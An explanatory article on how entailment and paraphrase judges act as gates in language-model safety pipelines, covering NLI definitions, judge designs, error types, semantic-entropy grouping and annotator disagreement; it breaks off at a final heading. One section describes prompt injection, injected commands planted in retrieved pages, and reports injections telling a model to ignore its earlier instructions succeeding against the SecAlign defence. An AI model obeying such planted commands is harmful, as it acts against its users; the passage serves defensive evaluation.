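# How Reliable Entailment and Paraphrase Judges Are as Gatekeepers in Safety Pipelines

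## What entailment and paraphrase judges do in a safety pipeline

An entailment judge is a model that takes two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. A paraphrase judge decides whether two texts mean the same thing. Developers who build on large language models place these judges at gates, the points in a pipeline where a verdict determines whether a text continues. For example, a research assistant might show its user an answer only if a judge finds that the retrieved documents support it. The underlying task, natural language inference (NLI), is older than these systems. In NLI, the *premise* is the text taken as given, and the *hypothesis* is the text the judge checks against it.

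### Entailment and paraphrase

In logic, one sentence entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. NLI uses a looser relation. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised the first competition for programs that detect it, defined it in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They wrote that a premise entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the premise, using ordinary background knowledge. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) gives the definition that became standard, in which a premise T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true".

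The words "most likely" affect how some pairs are labelled. One premise in the 2005 test data mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis states that he died in 1993. The PASCAL organisers noted that he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994, but they still marked the pair as an entailment.

*Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), by the philosopher Daniel Korman and his co-authors, shows that textual entailment and strict entailment can each hold without the other. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" textually entails that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Conversely, a set of axioms strictly entails all of its theorems, including those that no reader could work out, and a self-contradictory text strictly entails everything, but neither counts as textual entailment.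 Korman and colleagues also criticize the standard definition, because anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer that they are reading something, which the sentence does not entail. They propose that T entails H if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what H asserts from what T asserts. This change matters considerably for a gate, because a hasty inference that most readers make would pass under the old definition and fail under the new one.

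A premise that does not entail a hypothesis either contradicts it or is neutral, meaning the hypothesis could be true or false. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates all three labels with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true of the same photo.

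Entailment has a direction, and paraphrase is entailment in both directions. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, put this in logical terms. Let φ₁ and φ₂ stand for the meanings of two texts, B for shared background knowledge and ⊨ for logical entailment. The texts are paraphrases if and only if

(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁.

"Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if the background knowledge B includes the rule that whatever a person paints is that person's work. The reverse rule does not hold, because a person's work may be a symphony instead of a painting. A one-way test would accept this pair, but a two-way test with only the first rule in B would reject it. People are less strict in everyday practice. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis note that most would treat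 "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" and "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" as paraphrases, even though the second leaves open whether the bridge is finished.

The early competitions supplied fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues then built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions and, for each one, wrote a caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same method to build MultiNLI, whose 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including government documents, telephone calls and fiction. Many of the NLI classifiers now in use were trained on one or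 both. The premises are short, averaging 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MultiNLI. Because crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, both corpora also contain annotation artifacts, patterns that let a classifier predict the label without reasoning from the premise.

### Three kinds of judge

The first kind is a classifier that reads both texts together. The developer joins the premise and hypothesis into one input, with a separator between them, and a transformer network processes it so that each word can affect how every word in the other text is interpreted. A final layer outputs probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction, which sum to one. The gate then applies a rule to these numbers, such as accepting when the entailment probability exceeds a set value. The order of the inputs matters because one text can entail another without being entailed by it, so a paraphrase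 check has to run the classifier once in each order.

An embedding model turns each text separately into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers compare two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which reaches 1 when they point the same way, and accept the pair if the similarity is above some cut-off. This is much faster than running a joint classifier on every pair. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes a joint classifier almost 50 million comparisons, or about 65 hours on the hardware used, while computing 10,000 vectors took about five seconds. However, cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a premise from a hypothesis. The embedding model must also compress each text without access to the other. When Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on arguments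 about a topic absent from training, the larger embedding model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the joint model.

A prompted language model receives the two texts inside a written instruction and replies in words. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, asked a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, whether two sentences express the same meaning regardless of style. Their prompt included a warning about negations, an instruction to be strict and a requirement to answer only "Yes" or "No". The probability the model assigns to "Yes" can serve as a score. At Microsoft, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, had GPT-4 compare every sentence of an output with the source document and give reasons for each sentence it found unsupported. One unsupported sentence was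 enough to flag the whole output. Unlike the other two designs, a prompted model lets a developer describe almost any relation to check for. However, it is slower (7.9 seconds per request in the Microsoft system, against 1.2 for a classifier), and it may follow an instruction hidden in the text it is supposed to assess. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, prefer NLI classifiers partly because a model that outputs only probabilities cannot carry out a command.

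### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever the design, a gate that accepts or stops each item can produce four outcomes.

| | Item deserves acceptance | Item should be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | correct accept | false accept |
| **Judge rejects** | false reject | correct reject |

Precision is the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance, which is the top left cell divided by the top row's total. The base rate is the share of all items reaching the gate that deserve acceptance, which is the left column's total divided by the total number of items.

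The paraphrase judge of Pinneri and Louizos shows how these figures relate. They ran it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and for their working standard they treated an average rating of 4 or more as sameness of meaning. Their published error counts and rates imply the rest of the table:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 193 | 108 |
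| **Judge rejects** | 145 | 933 |

The judge was right on 82% of the pairs, but only 25% of the pairs met the standard, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 75%. Precision was 64%, meaning that more than a third of the pairs the judge accepted did not meet the standard. It accepted 57% of the pairs it should have accepted and rejected 90% of those it should have rejected, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 73%. When Pinneri and Louizos accepted only pairs for which the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.98, precision rose to 92%, but only 24 pairs were accepted and 316 good ones were rejected.

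The same judge's precision also changes with the base rate. The PASCAL organisers built their test data from equal numbers of true and false entailments and cautioned that scores on it do not directly predict performance in an application, where the mix may be quite different.

### The main jobs, and the dangerous error in each

**Checking answers against sources.** The source document is the premise, and the answer, or each sentence of it, is the hypothesis. Only entailment should pass, because a neutral verdict means the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim. In the Microsoft service that Wang and colleagues describe, an NLI classifier is one of three detectors whose scores another model combines. The service at first blocked everything it flagged, about 3.2% of outputs over a month of traffic. It later sent flagged outputs to GPT-4 for rewriting, and the block rate fell to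 0.58%. A false accept is the dangerous error, because an unsupported claim then reaches a user who has reason to think it was checked. A false reject blocks a good answer or triggers an unnecessary rewrite.

False accepts are also harder to observe than false rejects. In one offline trial, the service examined 630 points from summaries and flagged 25. A human checker agreed with 15 of those flags, so the other ten were false rejects. The checker reviewed only the flagged points, so the number of unsupported points among the other 605 is unknown.

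**Removing injected instructions.** Attackers can plant commands, such as an order to forward a customer database, in web pages or emails that a system retrieves. A judge can compare each retrieved sentence with the user's instruction and drop those that conflict with it, as the sanitiser SONAR does. The gate has to let neutral sentences through, whereas source checking rejects them. "Summarize this document" neither entails nor contradicts a sentence about a company's revenue, so a gate that stopped neutral sentences would delete the document. A false accept passes the attacker's command to a model that may have the tools to carry it out. The harm from a false reject depends on how much text the gate discards at once. Losing one sentence is usually tolerable, but discarding a fifty-page report over one suspicious line makes the system useless for that task.

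**Judges check that rewritten test texts keep their meaning.** Safety testers reword prompts or responses to see whether a model's behaviour depends on phrasing. Pinneri and Louizos did this with guard models, which score texts as safe or unsafe, and used their paraphrase judge to discard rewrites whose meaning had changed. If the judge accepts a rewrite with a different meaning (a false accept), a change in the guard's score may be correct, but the tester will record it as a fault. One of their printed examples raises this concern. The guard's safety score rose from 0.21 for "Don't let anyone in" to 0.90 for "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second sentence lets authorised people in and the first does not. If developers then train the guard to score such pairs alike, the judge's error also affects the guard. False rejects do less harm because testers can easily produce another rewrite,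 but a judge that rejects the rewrites that differ most in wording will leave a test that is too easy.

**Grouping sampled answers by meaning.** Language models sometimes invent a different answer each time they receive the same question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers, usually ten, and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. The entropy is zero if all ten answers share a meaning, and log 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly into two groups. The system can decline to answer when the entropy is high. Across 30 combinations of task and model, the method separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is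 perfect. Entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings scored 0.69.

The grouping judge need not be an NLI classifier. Farquhar and colleagues also used general language models, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. Other work, such as the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026), still uses two-way entailment.

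The judge's mistakes affect the gate by changing the entropy. The dangerous mistake is merging different answers, which lowers the entropy and lets an invented answer pass. Splitting equivalent answers raises the entropy, so the system refuses a question it could have answered. Farquhar and colleagues report an example of wrongful splitting in which a model, asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct reply. Even a flawless judge would not help with a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, because the entropy would be zero.

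### What "positive" means

Papers differ in what they count as a positive, so readers need to check this before comparing published error rates. Wang and colleagues count a detected hallucination as a positive, so their false negative is a missed hallucination, which at a gate is a false accept. Pinneri and Louizos count a verdict of "same meaning" as a positive, so for them a false accept is a false positive. Harm detectors generally follow the Microsoft pattern, with harm as the positive class. The meaning of "precision" also depends on this choice. The 60% precision that Wang and colleagues report for the 25 flags is the share of stopped items that deserved stopping, so it isn't comparable to the 64% for the paraphrase judge, which describes accepted items.

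In attack evaluation, a judge reads a model's response and decides whether an attack worked, so a positive is a successful attack. A false positive counts a failed attack as successful and makes the system look weaker than it is. A false negative misses a successful attack, which is the worse error for anyone deciding whether a defence is good enough to deploy. Datta and colleagues criticise earlier tests of the defence SecAlign for missing successful attacks. Those tests looked for the attacker's task only at the beginning of the response, but models often began with the legitimate task and carried out the injected one afterwards. When Datta and colleagues re-evaluated SecAlign on the AlpacaFarm test set, 38% of plain injections succeeded, as did 22% of those that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

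## Specifying the relation the judge must check

A gate can fail even when its judge makes no mistake, if the developer chose the wrong relation for it to check. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes such a case in a router, a program that passes a question to a larger model when a small one seems unsure. The router sampled several answers from the small model, grouped those that entailed each other, and treated disagreement between the groups as uncertainty. Asked for the capital of Australia, nearly all the samples said Canberra, but several added invented details, including a wrong region and made-up statistics. A short answer does not entail these extra claims, so the NLI classifier correctly kept the answers apart, and the measured uncertainty rose to its maximum despite the agreement on Canberra.

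Pishehvar and colleagues fixed this by extracting a short final answer from each sample and comparing only those answers. The right relation to check depends on what the system does with the text afterwards. Comparing final answers suits a router, which has to detect whether the small model answers consistently. It would be a poor choice for a gate that shows users the full text, because extraction removes the made-up statistics before the judge can compare them.

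### Four choices that change the verdict

In each row of this table, one choice by the developer flips the verdict on the same pair of texts.

| Choice | Texts | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | "The pump failed at noon on Tuesday" and "The pump failed on Tuesday" | One way: accept | Both ways: reject |
| Strictness | "Ana took the antibiotic and her fever went down" and "The antibiotic reduced Ana's fever" | Typical reader: accept | Strict: reject |
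| Amount of text | An article that reports a minister's resignation and retracts the report in its last line, and "The minister resigned" | Opening paragraph: accept | Whole article: reject |
| Question | "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" | No question: compatible | "When did she first win?": contradictory |

A check against a source needs entailment in only one direction, from the source to the text. A good summary leaves out most of its source, so a two-way test would reject it. A rewrite needs entailment in both directions. A one-way test would accept "Visitors must sign in" as a rewrite of "Visitors must show a pass and sign in", because the original entails it, even though it drops a requirement.

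**Strictness.** Most readers would infer that the antibiotic brought the fever down, but fevers also go down without treatment. A gate for medical advice should probably reject the inference, while a gate for news summaries might let it through. The proposal by Korman and colleagues to count only justified inferences helps here but leaves open how much justification is enough, and readers disagree about that. With a prompted language model, the developer can write the standard into the instructions. An NLI classifier learns its standard from the crowdworkers who wrote and labelled its training data, and the developer can change that standard only by retraining the classifier.

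**Amount of text.** A judge that reads an article one paragraph at a time can miss a retraction at the end or reject a true claim that combines facts from two paragraphs. The answer can also be checked whole or sentence by sentence. One verdict on a ten-sentence answer does not show which sentence lacks support, but a sentence on its own may be impossible to check. For example, a judge cannot check "He resigned in March" without the text that identifies "he". Splitting an answer into sentences also gives the judge more chances to make an error.

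**Question.** Both sentences in the last row are true, because Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. They conflict only as answers to the same question. A question can also make two texts with different meanings equivalent as answers. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer to "What is the capital of France?", although "Paris" on its own doesn't say that it is the capital.

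### Grouping answers by two-way entailment

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and its result depends on all of these choices. The usual grouping method is greedy, which means that it places each answer once and never revises the decision. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) prints a version in pseudocode:

1. Sample n answers to the question and put the first in a group of its own.
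2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing group, running the judge once in each direction.
3. If both verdicts are "entailment", add the answer to that group. If no group accepts it, start a new one.
4. Repeat until every answer has a group.

The entropy formula, −Σ p log p, then needs a probability p for each group. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the answers. If the developer can see the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, p can instead be the group's share of their total probability. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the two estimates are almost identical on average. Dividing the entropy by log n, where n is the number of samples, puts it between 0 and 1, so developers can compare runs with different n.

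Suppose a model gives five answers when asked when a museum opened:

- A: "January 2000"
- B: "2000"
- C: "February 2000"
- D: "In January 2000"
- E: "1999"

A strict two-way judge groups A with D but keeps B separate, because "January 2000" entails "2000" but "2000" does not entail "January 2000". The groups are {A, D}, {B}, {C} and {E}, with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is −(0.4 log 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log 0.2), or about 1.33, against a maximum of log 5, or 1.61. This suggests high uncertainty, although four of the model's five answers give the year 2000.

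A developer might therefore relax the relation. *VISTA* (2026), which audits models that answer questions about images, instructs its judge to ignore "differences in wording or detail level" and compare core claims. In the same prompt, it also instructs the judge to decide whether one response "logically entails" the other. These instructions conflict for "January 2000" and "2000", so the verdict depends on which instruction the judge gives more weight.

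### Why the order of comparison matters

If the judge does ignore the level of detail, it matches B with A, C and D but still keeps January and February apart. This relation is not transitive, because A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. The groups that the greedy method produces from the same verdicts then depend on which answer comes first.

| Order of answers | Groups | Entropy |
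|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | {B, A, C, D}, {E} | 0.50 |
| A, B, C, D, E | {A, B, D}, {C}, {E} | 0.95 |
| C, B, A, D, E | {C, B}, {A, D}, {E} | 1.05 |

A gate that refuses to answer when the entropy exceeds 0.8 would answer in the first case and refuse in the other two. The example extends one in *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026), where a rule for comparing dates treats a missing month or day as matching anything. Chejarla points out that under such a rule, the greedily formed groups, and therefore the entropy, can depend on sample order.

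Sameness of meaning is transitive, and *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) lists transitivity among its requirements for grouping texts. A judge's verdicts may not be transitive, even when the developer asks for strict equivalence. For example, if the gate accepts a pair when the entailment probability exceeds 0.5 in both directions, a classifier could give A and B 0.6, B and C 0.6, and A and C 0.4, so the gate would accept the first two pairs and reject the third.

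Implementations deal with this differently. *VISTA* compares every pair of answers and groups any two connected by a chain of matches. The order has no effect, but a single wrong match can join two large groups. In the museum example, this method always groups January with February and gives an entropy of 0.50. Grouping different answers together is the more dangerous kind of error for a gate.

*Propaganda AI* (2025), a study of how language models' responses diverge in meaning, starts a group from each ungrouped answer and compares that answer with all the later ones. Its pseudocode does not check whether a later answer already belongs to a group, so the answer can be moved to a new one. With the order A, C, B, D, E, answer B would first join A and then move to C. Two systems described as using "two-way entailment clustering" can therefore produce different entropies from the same answers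 and verdicts. A simple test is to shuffle the answers several times and count how often the gate's decision changes.

Even with perfect grouping, the entropy estimate would be imperfect, because a small sample can miss some of the meanings a model would produce. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each meaning's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. With five or more meanings, the rarest would appear less than once on average in ten samples. Missing meanings lower the estimate and wrongly splitting one meaning into several groups raises it, so the two errors can partly cancel. A plausible average entropy is therefore weak evidence that the grouping works.

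### How closely the groups match human judgement

McCabe and colleagues also compared automatic groupings of answers with one human annotator's. With GPT-4-turbo's help, they wrote 131 questions that each had several correct answers, and they had GPT-4o-mini answer every question 100 times. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the automatic method and the annotator agreed on whether the two belonged together.

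| Method | Agreement when the annotator found several meanings | Agreement when the annotator found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with the question | 84% | 80% |
| NLI classifier, without the question | 85% | 89% |
| Embeddings, distance of 0.05 | 82% | 77% |
| Embeddings, distance of 0.15 | 66% | 76% |

In the right-hand column, the annotator put all the answers in one group, so every disagreement is a wrongful split. GPT-4o-mini wrongly split 20% of those pairs, and the NLI classifier split 11%. At a gate, these errors would lead to unnecessary refusals. The middle column mixes wrongful splits with wrongful merges, so it does not show how often wrongful merges, the more dangerous error, occurred.

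The embedding results depend heavily on the distance at which the method links two answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, offer a likely reason. They took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model replace only the key fact, such as changing the author of *The Origin of Species* from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. A general sentence encoder gave the original and altered answers an average cosine similarity of 0.91, or a distance of 0.09. At that distance, a limit of 0.05 would keep the two answers separate, while a limit of 0.15 would merge them. The two studies used different encoders, whose scales may not match, but the result suggests that systems that group answers at a similarity of 0.75 may also merge answers that state different facts.

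Chejarla audited wrongful merges by a small NLI classifier. The classifier merged 9,812 of 297,463 pairs of short answers to trivia and search questions. In a random sample of 200 merged pairs, he judged 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of distinct names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different fruits. The true rate of clear errors is plausibly between 5% and 13%. The audit had a single rater and covered only merged pairs, so it does not estimate how many equivalent answers the classifier kept apart.

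In the same experiment, Chejarla found that exact matching, a much simpler relation, worked better than the entailment classifier. The matching ignored capitalization, punctuation and articles. He scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Switching from exact matching to entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points on these two sets of questions. He thinks a larger classifier would avoid most of the wrong merges, but he did not test one. For answers of a word or two, an entailment judge should at least have to beat exact matching.

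Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give a more reassuring figure in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They write that audits of grouping by prompted language models found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions, with most errors on long-winded refusals, and they cite *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) as the source. But Lamb and colleagues used an NLI classifier, not a prompted language model, to form the groups in their main experiments. They also put worked examples in their prompts to keep the answers short.

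The 94% is therefore a second-hand figure, and it does not transfer easily to other judges. Matta and colleagues themselves use a different procedure, in which a language model reads responses one at a time and assigns each to an existing label or creates a new one. Evidence about two-way entailment does not show how accurate that procedure is.

### Added detail and the missing question

Hoche and colleagues measured how strongly differences in length and form affect an NLI classifier. They collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one answer was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". These pairs scored 0.29 on average, where 1 means full equivalence. The average was 0.27 when they compared full sentences with bare reference answers such as "Paris". A gate with a cut-off of 0.5 would treat many of these pairs as different,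 although the averages don't give the rejection rate.

It helps to separate three kinds of added detail, because they need different remedies:

- **Words that repeat the question.** "The capital of France is Paris" adds nothing to "Paris" once the judge knows the question, so supplying the question should solve the problem.
- **Correct extra facts.** "1 October 1998" is more precise than "1998" whether or not the judge sees the question. The developer has to decide whether the year alone is enough.
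- **Invented extra facts.** The Canberra answers agree on what the question asked and differ on everything else. Comparing extracted answers solves the grouping problem, but a separate check must then cover the extra claims.

Supplying the question can distort the judge's scores. Pishehvar and colleagues put each question and answer in a template, labelled "Question:" and "Answer:", to help the classifier interpret short replies. Entailment probabilities fell, even for answers with almost identical wording, and the entropy rose. They turned the template off by default. This evidence comes from a log of software faults, not a controlled experiment, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it usually is.

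Hoche and colleagues argue the opposite, that a judge must be given the question to determine whether two answers agree. The Marie Curie example supports them, because no judge could determine that 1903 and 1911 conflict without the question.

Both findings can hold because a judge can need information and still handle it poorly in an unfamiliar format. Pishehvar and colleagues used a classifier trained on MultiNLI, whose examples are mostly ordinary statements rather than labelled questions and answers. The template therefore gave the classifier useful information in a format it had not learned to handle.

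A developer can provide the same information by turning each answer into a full statement, such as "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1903", or, if the judge is a prompted language model, by including the question in the prompt. Hoche and colleagues instead trained an encoder on questions and answers together. They sampled ten answers to each question and had another language model mark each one right or wrong. They then trained the encoder to place two right answers close together and a wrong answer to the same question further away.

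After training, the average similarity between the correct answers and their altered versions fell from 0.91 to 0.45. Using the new encoder in existing uncertainty methods improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. Training with wrong answers to the same question gave an average AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.705 for answers to different questions. An encoder can recognise an answer to a different question from its topic alone, but it has to represent the fact itself to distinguish between two answers to the same question, such as Darwin and Wallace.

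The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but false for "Name a continent", where "Asia" and "Africa" are both correct. An encoder trained on questions like the second would learn to treat different answers as if they meant the same thing. Hoche and colleagues trained on factual questions that mostly have one answer, so a developer whose users ask open-ended questions would need to retest the encoder.

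A developer can easily check any format by having the judge compare an answer with an exact copy of itself. Identical texts entail each other, so if the judge does not report entailment in both directions, the problem is in the format or the judge.

### When a field has its own standard of sameness

A general similarity measure may not capture the relation a gate must check. In contract law, for example, a *void* contract never had legal effect, while a *voidable* one is valid until a party sets it aside. An embedding model represents sentences that differ only in this word almost identically, even though they give the parties different rights. Conversely, "null and void" and "of no legal effect" share few words but can have the same consequence.

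David Beauchemin and colleagues developed *JUDGEBERT*, a measure of whether a simplified French legal text keeps the legal meaning of the original, and FrJUDGE, a dataset for assessing legal meaning between pairs of texts. *JUDGEBERT*'s scores correlated better with human judgements than those of existing measures. It was also the only measure to pass both sanity checks, which required a score of 100% for identical sentences and 0% for unrelated ones. General embedding models can easily fail the second check because they often give unrelated sentences a cosine similarity well above zero.

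These checks are worth running on any paraphrase judge, but they test only extreme cases. A judge could pass both and still treat "void" and "voidable" as equivalent. To test for this error, the developer needs pairs that look alike but differ in legal effect, and a lawyer to identify them.

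## Labelling test cases when annotators disagree

A developer measures a judge's error rate by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same texts. When people disagree, the rate depends on whose labels count as correct. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a MultiNLI item with the premise "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again." and the hypothesis "Sir James thinks it's absurd." A nod usually signals agreement, but not always, and of the 100 people who labelled the pair, 63 chose entailment, 35 chose neutral and 2 chose contradiction.

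### What a majority label hides

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose entailment and 40 choose neutral. Most benchmarks keep only the majority label, so this item looks the same in the test set as one on which all 100 raters agreed. A judge that answers "neutral" is marked wrong and gets no more credit than one that answers "contradiction", which no rater chose.

Benchmarks also tend to use about five raters per item. If five people were drawn at random from this population, a majority would choose neutral 32% of the time, and the same judge would then be right.

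Items that annotators disagree on can determine which judge looks better. Suppose a test set has 800 clear items and 200 on which annotators split 60 to 40 between entailment and neutral. On the split items, judge A always sides with the majority and judge B with the minority.

| | Accuracy on clear items | Overall, if the majority is correct | Overall, if the stricter minority is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
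| **Judge A** | 95% | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| **Judge B** | 98% | 78.4% | 98.4% |

Judge B makes fewer than half as many mistakes as judge A on the clear items, yet it scores almost 18 points lower against the majority labels. If the gate checks medical advice and the developer wants the strict reading, judge A's verdicts on the split items are 200 false accepts, all scored as correct under the majority labels.

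### Four sources of disagreement

Annotators can disagree because the text is ambiguous. In one MultiNLI premise, a speaker complains that a place is not large enough, then mentions that about forty thousand people squeezed in. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction, because "many" has no fixed meaning.

Annotators can also disagree because they make different background assumptions. In another example, the premise is that the father of Jahangir's wife, Nur Jahan, served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis is that Jahangir held that office. Annotators who assume there was only one Mughal Prime Minister choose contradiction, while those who allow for two at different times choose neutral. Of the 100 labels, 45 were neutral, 31 were contradiction and 24 were entailment.

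**Some annotators are consistently stricter than others about what "follows" from a premise.** Readers of the Sir James item can picture the same scene and still disagree about whether a likely conclusion is enough for entailment. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes one annotator who rejects indirect inferences and chooses neutral when in doubt. A written rule can reduce this kind of disagreement. The guidelines for contracts in *Know Your Limits* (2026) allow entailment only when the premise explicitly guarantees the hypothesis. Under them, "must disclose" entails "may disclose", but not the reverse.

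Some disagreements are plain mistakes. In one example from a 2024 study, the premise is that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis is that they helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment and gave an explanation about a speaker who "does not understand", though neither text mentions such a speaker. The annotator later withdrew the entailment label.

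Developers should correct mistakes, but the other three sources of disagreement require a decision about what the gate should accept. Searching for difficult grammar will not find many of the items that need such a decision. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) found that features such as negation and quantifiers accounted for only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. The data came from items that had already divided annotators, so the figure may differ for ordinary text.

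### Disagreement that persists with more raters

If disagreement were only noise, more ratings would reveal a single correct answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 500 pairs from five datasets. They showed each pair to 50 raters, who rated on a slider how likely the hypothesis was. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

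For each sentence pair, researchers fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to the ratings, then tested the fit on ten held-back ratings. Most pairs had one consensus, but 20% had a substantial second peak. The extra peaks generally helped predict the held-back ratings, so they reflected a repeatable division among annotators.

Giving raters more context did not reduce their disagreement. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when the premise was a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski caution that longer texts take more effort, which could itself make ratings less consistent. Their measure of multiple peaks did not rise significantly between sentences and paragraphs. Still, a developer whose gate checks long documents should not assume that the extra text will resolve annotators' disagreements.

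In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built a larger dataset, ChaosNLI, by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. To exclude careless workers, they gave an entry test, which about 40% failed, and mixed in items with known answers.

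The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. For example, three of five annotators had originally agreed that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was listening to music, but 93 of 100 new raters chose neutral. Nie and colleagues selected contested items, so the changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

Even with 100 raters, the majority label can depend on who the raters are. A second group of 100 relabelled a sample of 200 MultiNLI items, and its majority label matched the first group's on only 86% of them.

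The classifiers that Nie and colleagues tested were right on about 90% of the items annotators agreed on most and about 50% of those they agreed on least. A judge's overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the share of contested items in the test set.

### Separating mistakes from legitimate variation

Label counts alone can't show whether a minority label is a mistake or a reasonable reading. To tell the two apart, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI and write a sentence explaining each label. They could choose more than one label per item. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The study counted a label as an error if the annotators who chose it no longer accepted any of the explanations they had given for it.

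By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or about 15%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 items (37.6%). That figure must come from a looser count, because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items. After they removed the errors, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, but items still had 1.5 valid labels on average.

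Under this definition, the annotator who gave a label decides whether it stands. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as five or six cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction and later withdrew it, so the label counted as an error, even though two of the other three annotators found the explanation for it valid.

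The study also tested whether rare labels tend to be mistakes. Ranking the labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI raters had chosen them put 35 real errors in the top 100, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. Ranking them by approvals from the other three annotators put 47 there, and using GPT-4, which was also given the explanations, put 46. A developer who deletes minority labels to clean a test set will therefore also delete many legitimate readings.

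### How corrected labels changed a ranking

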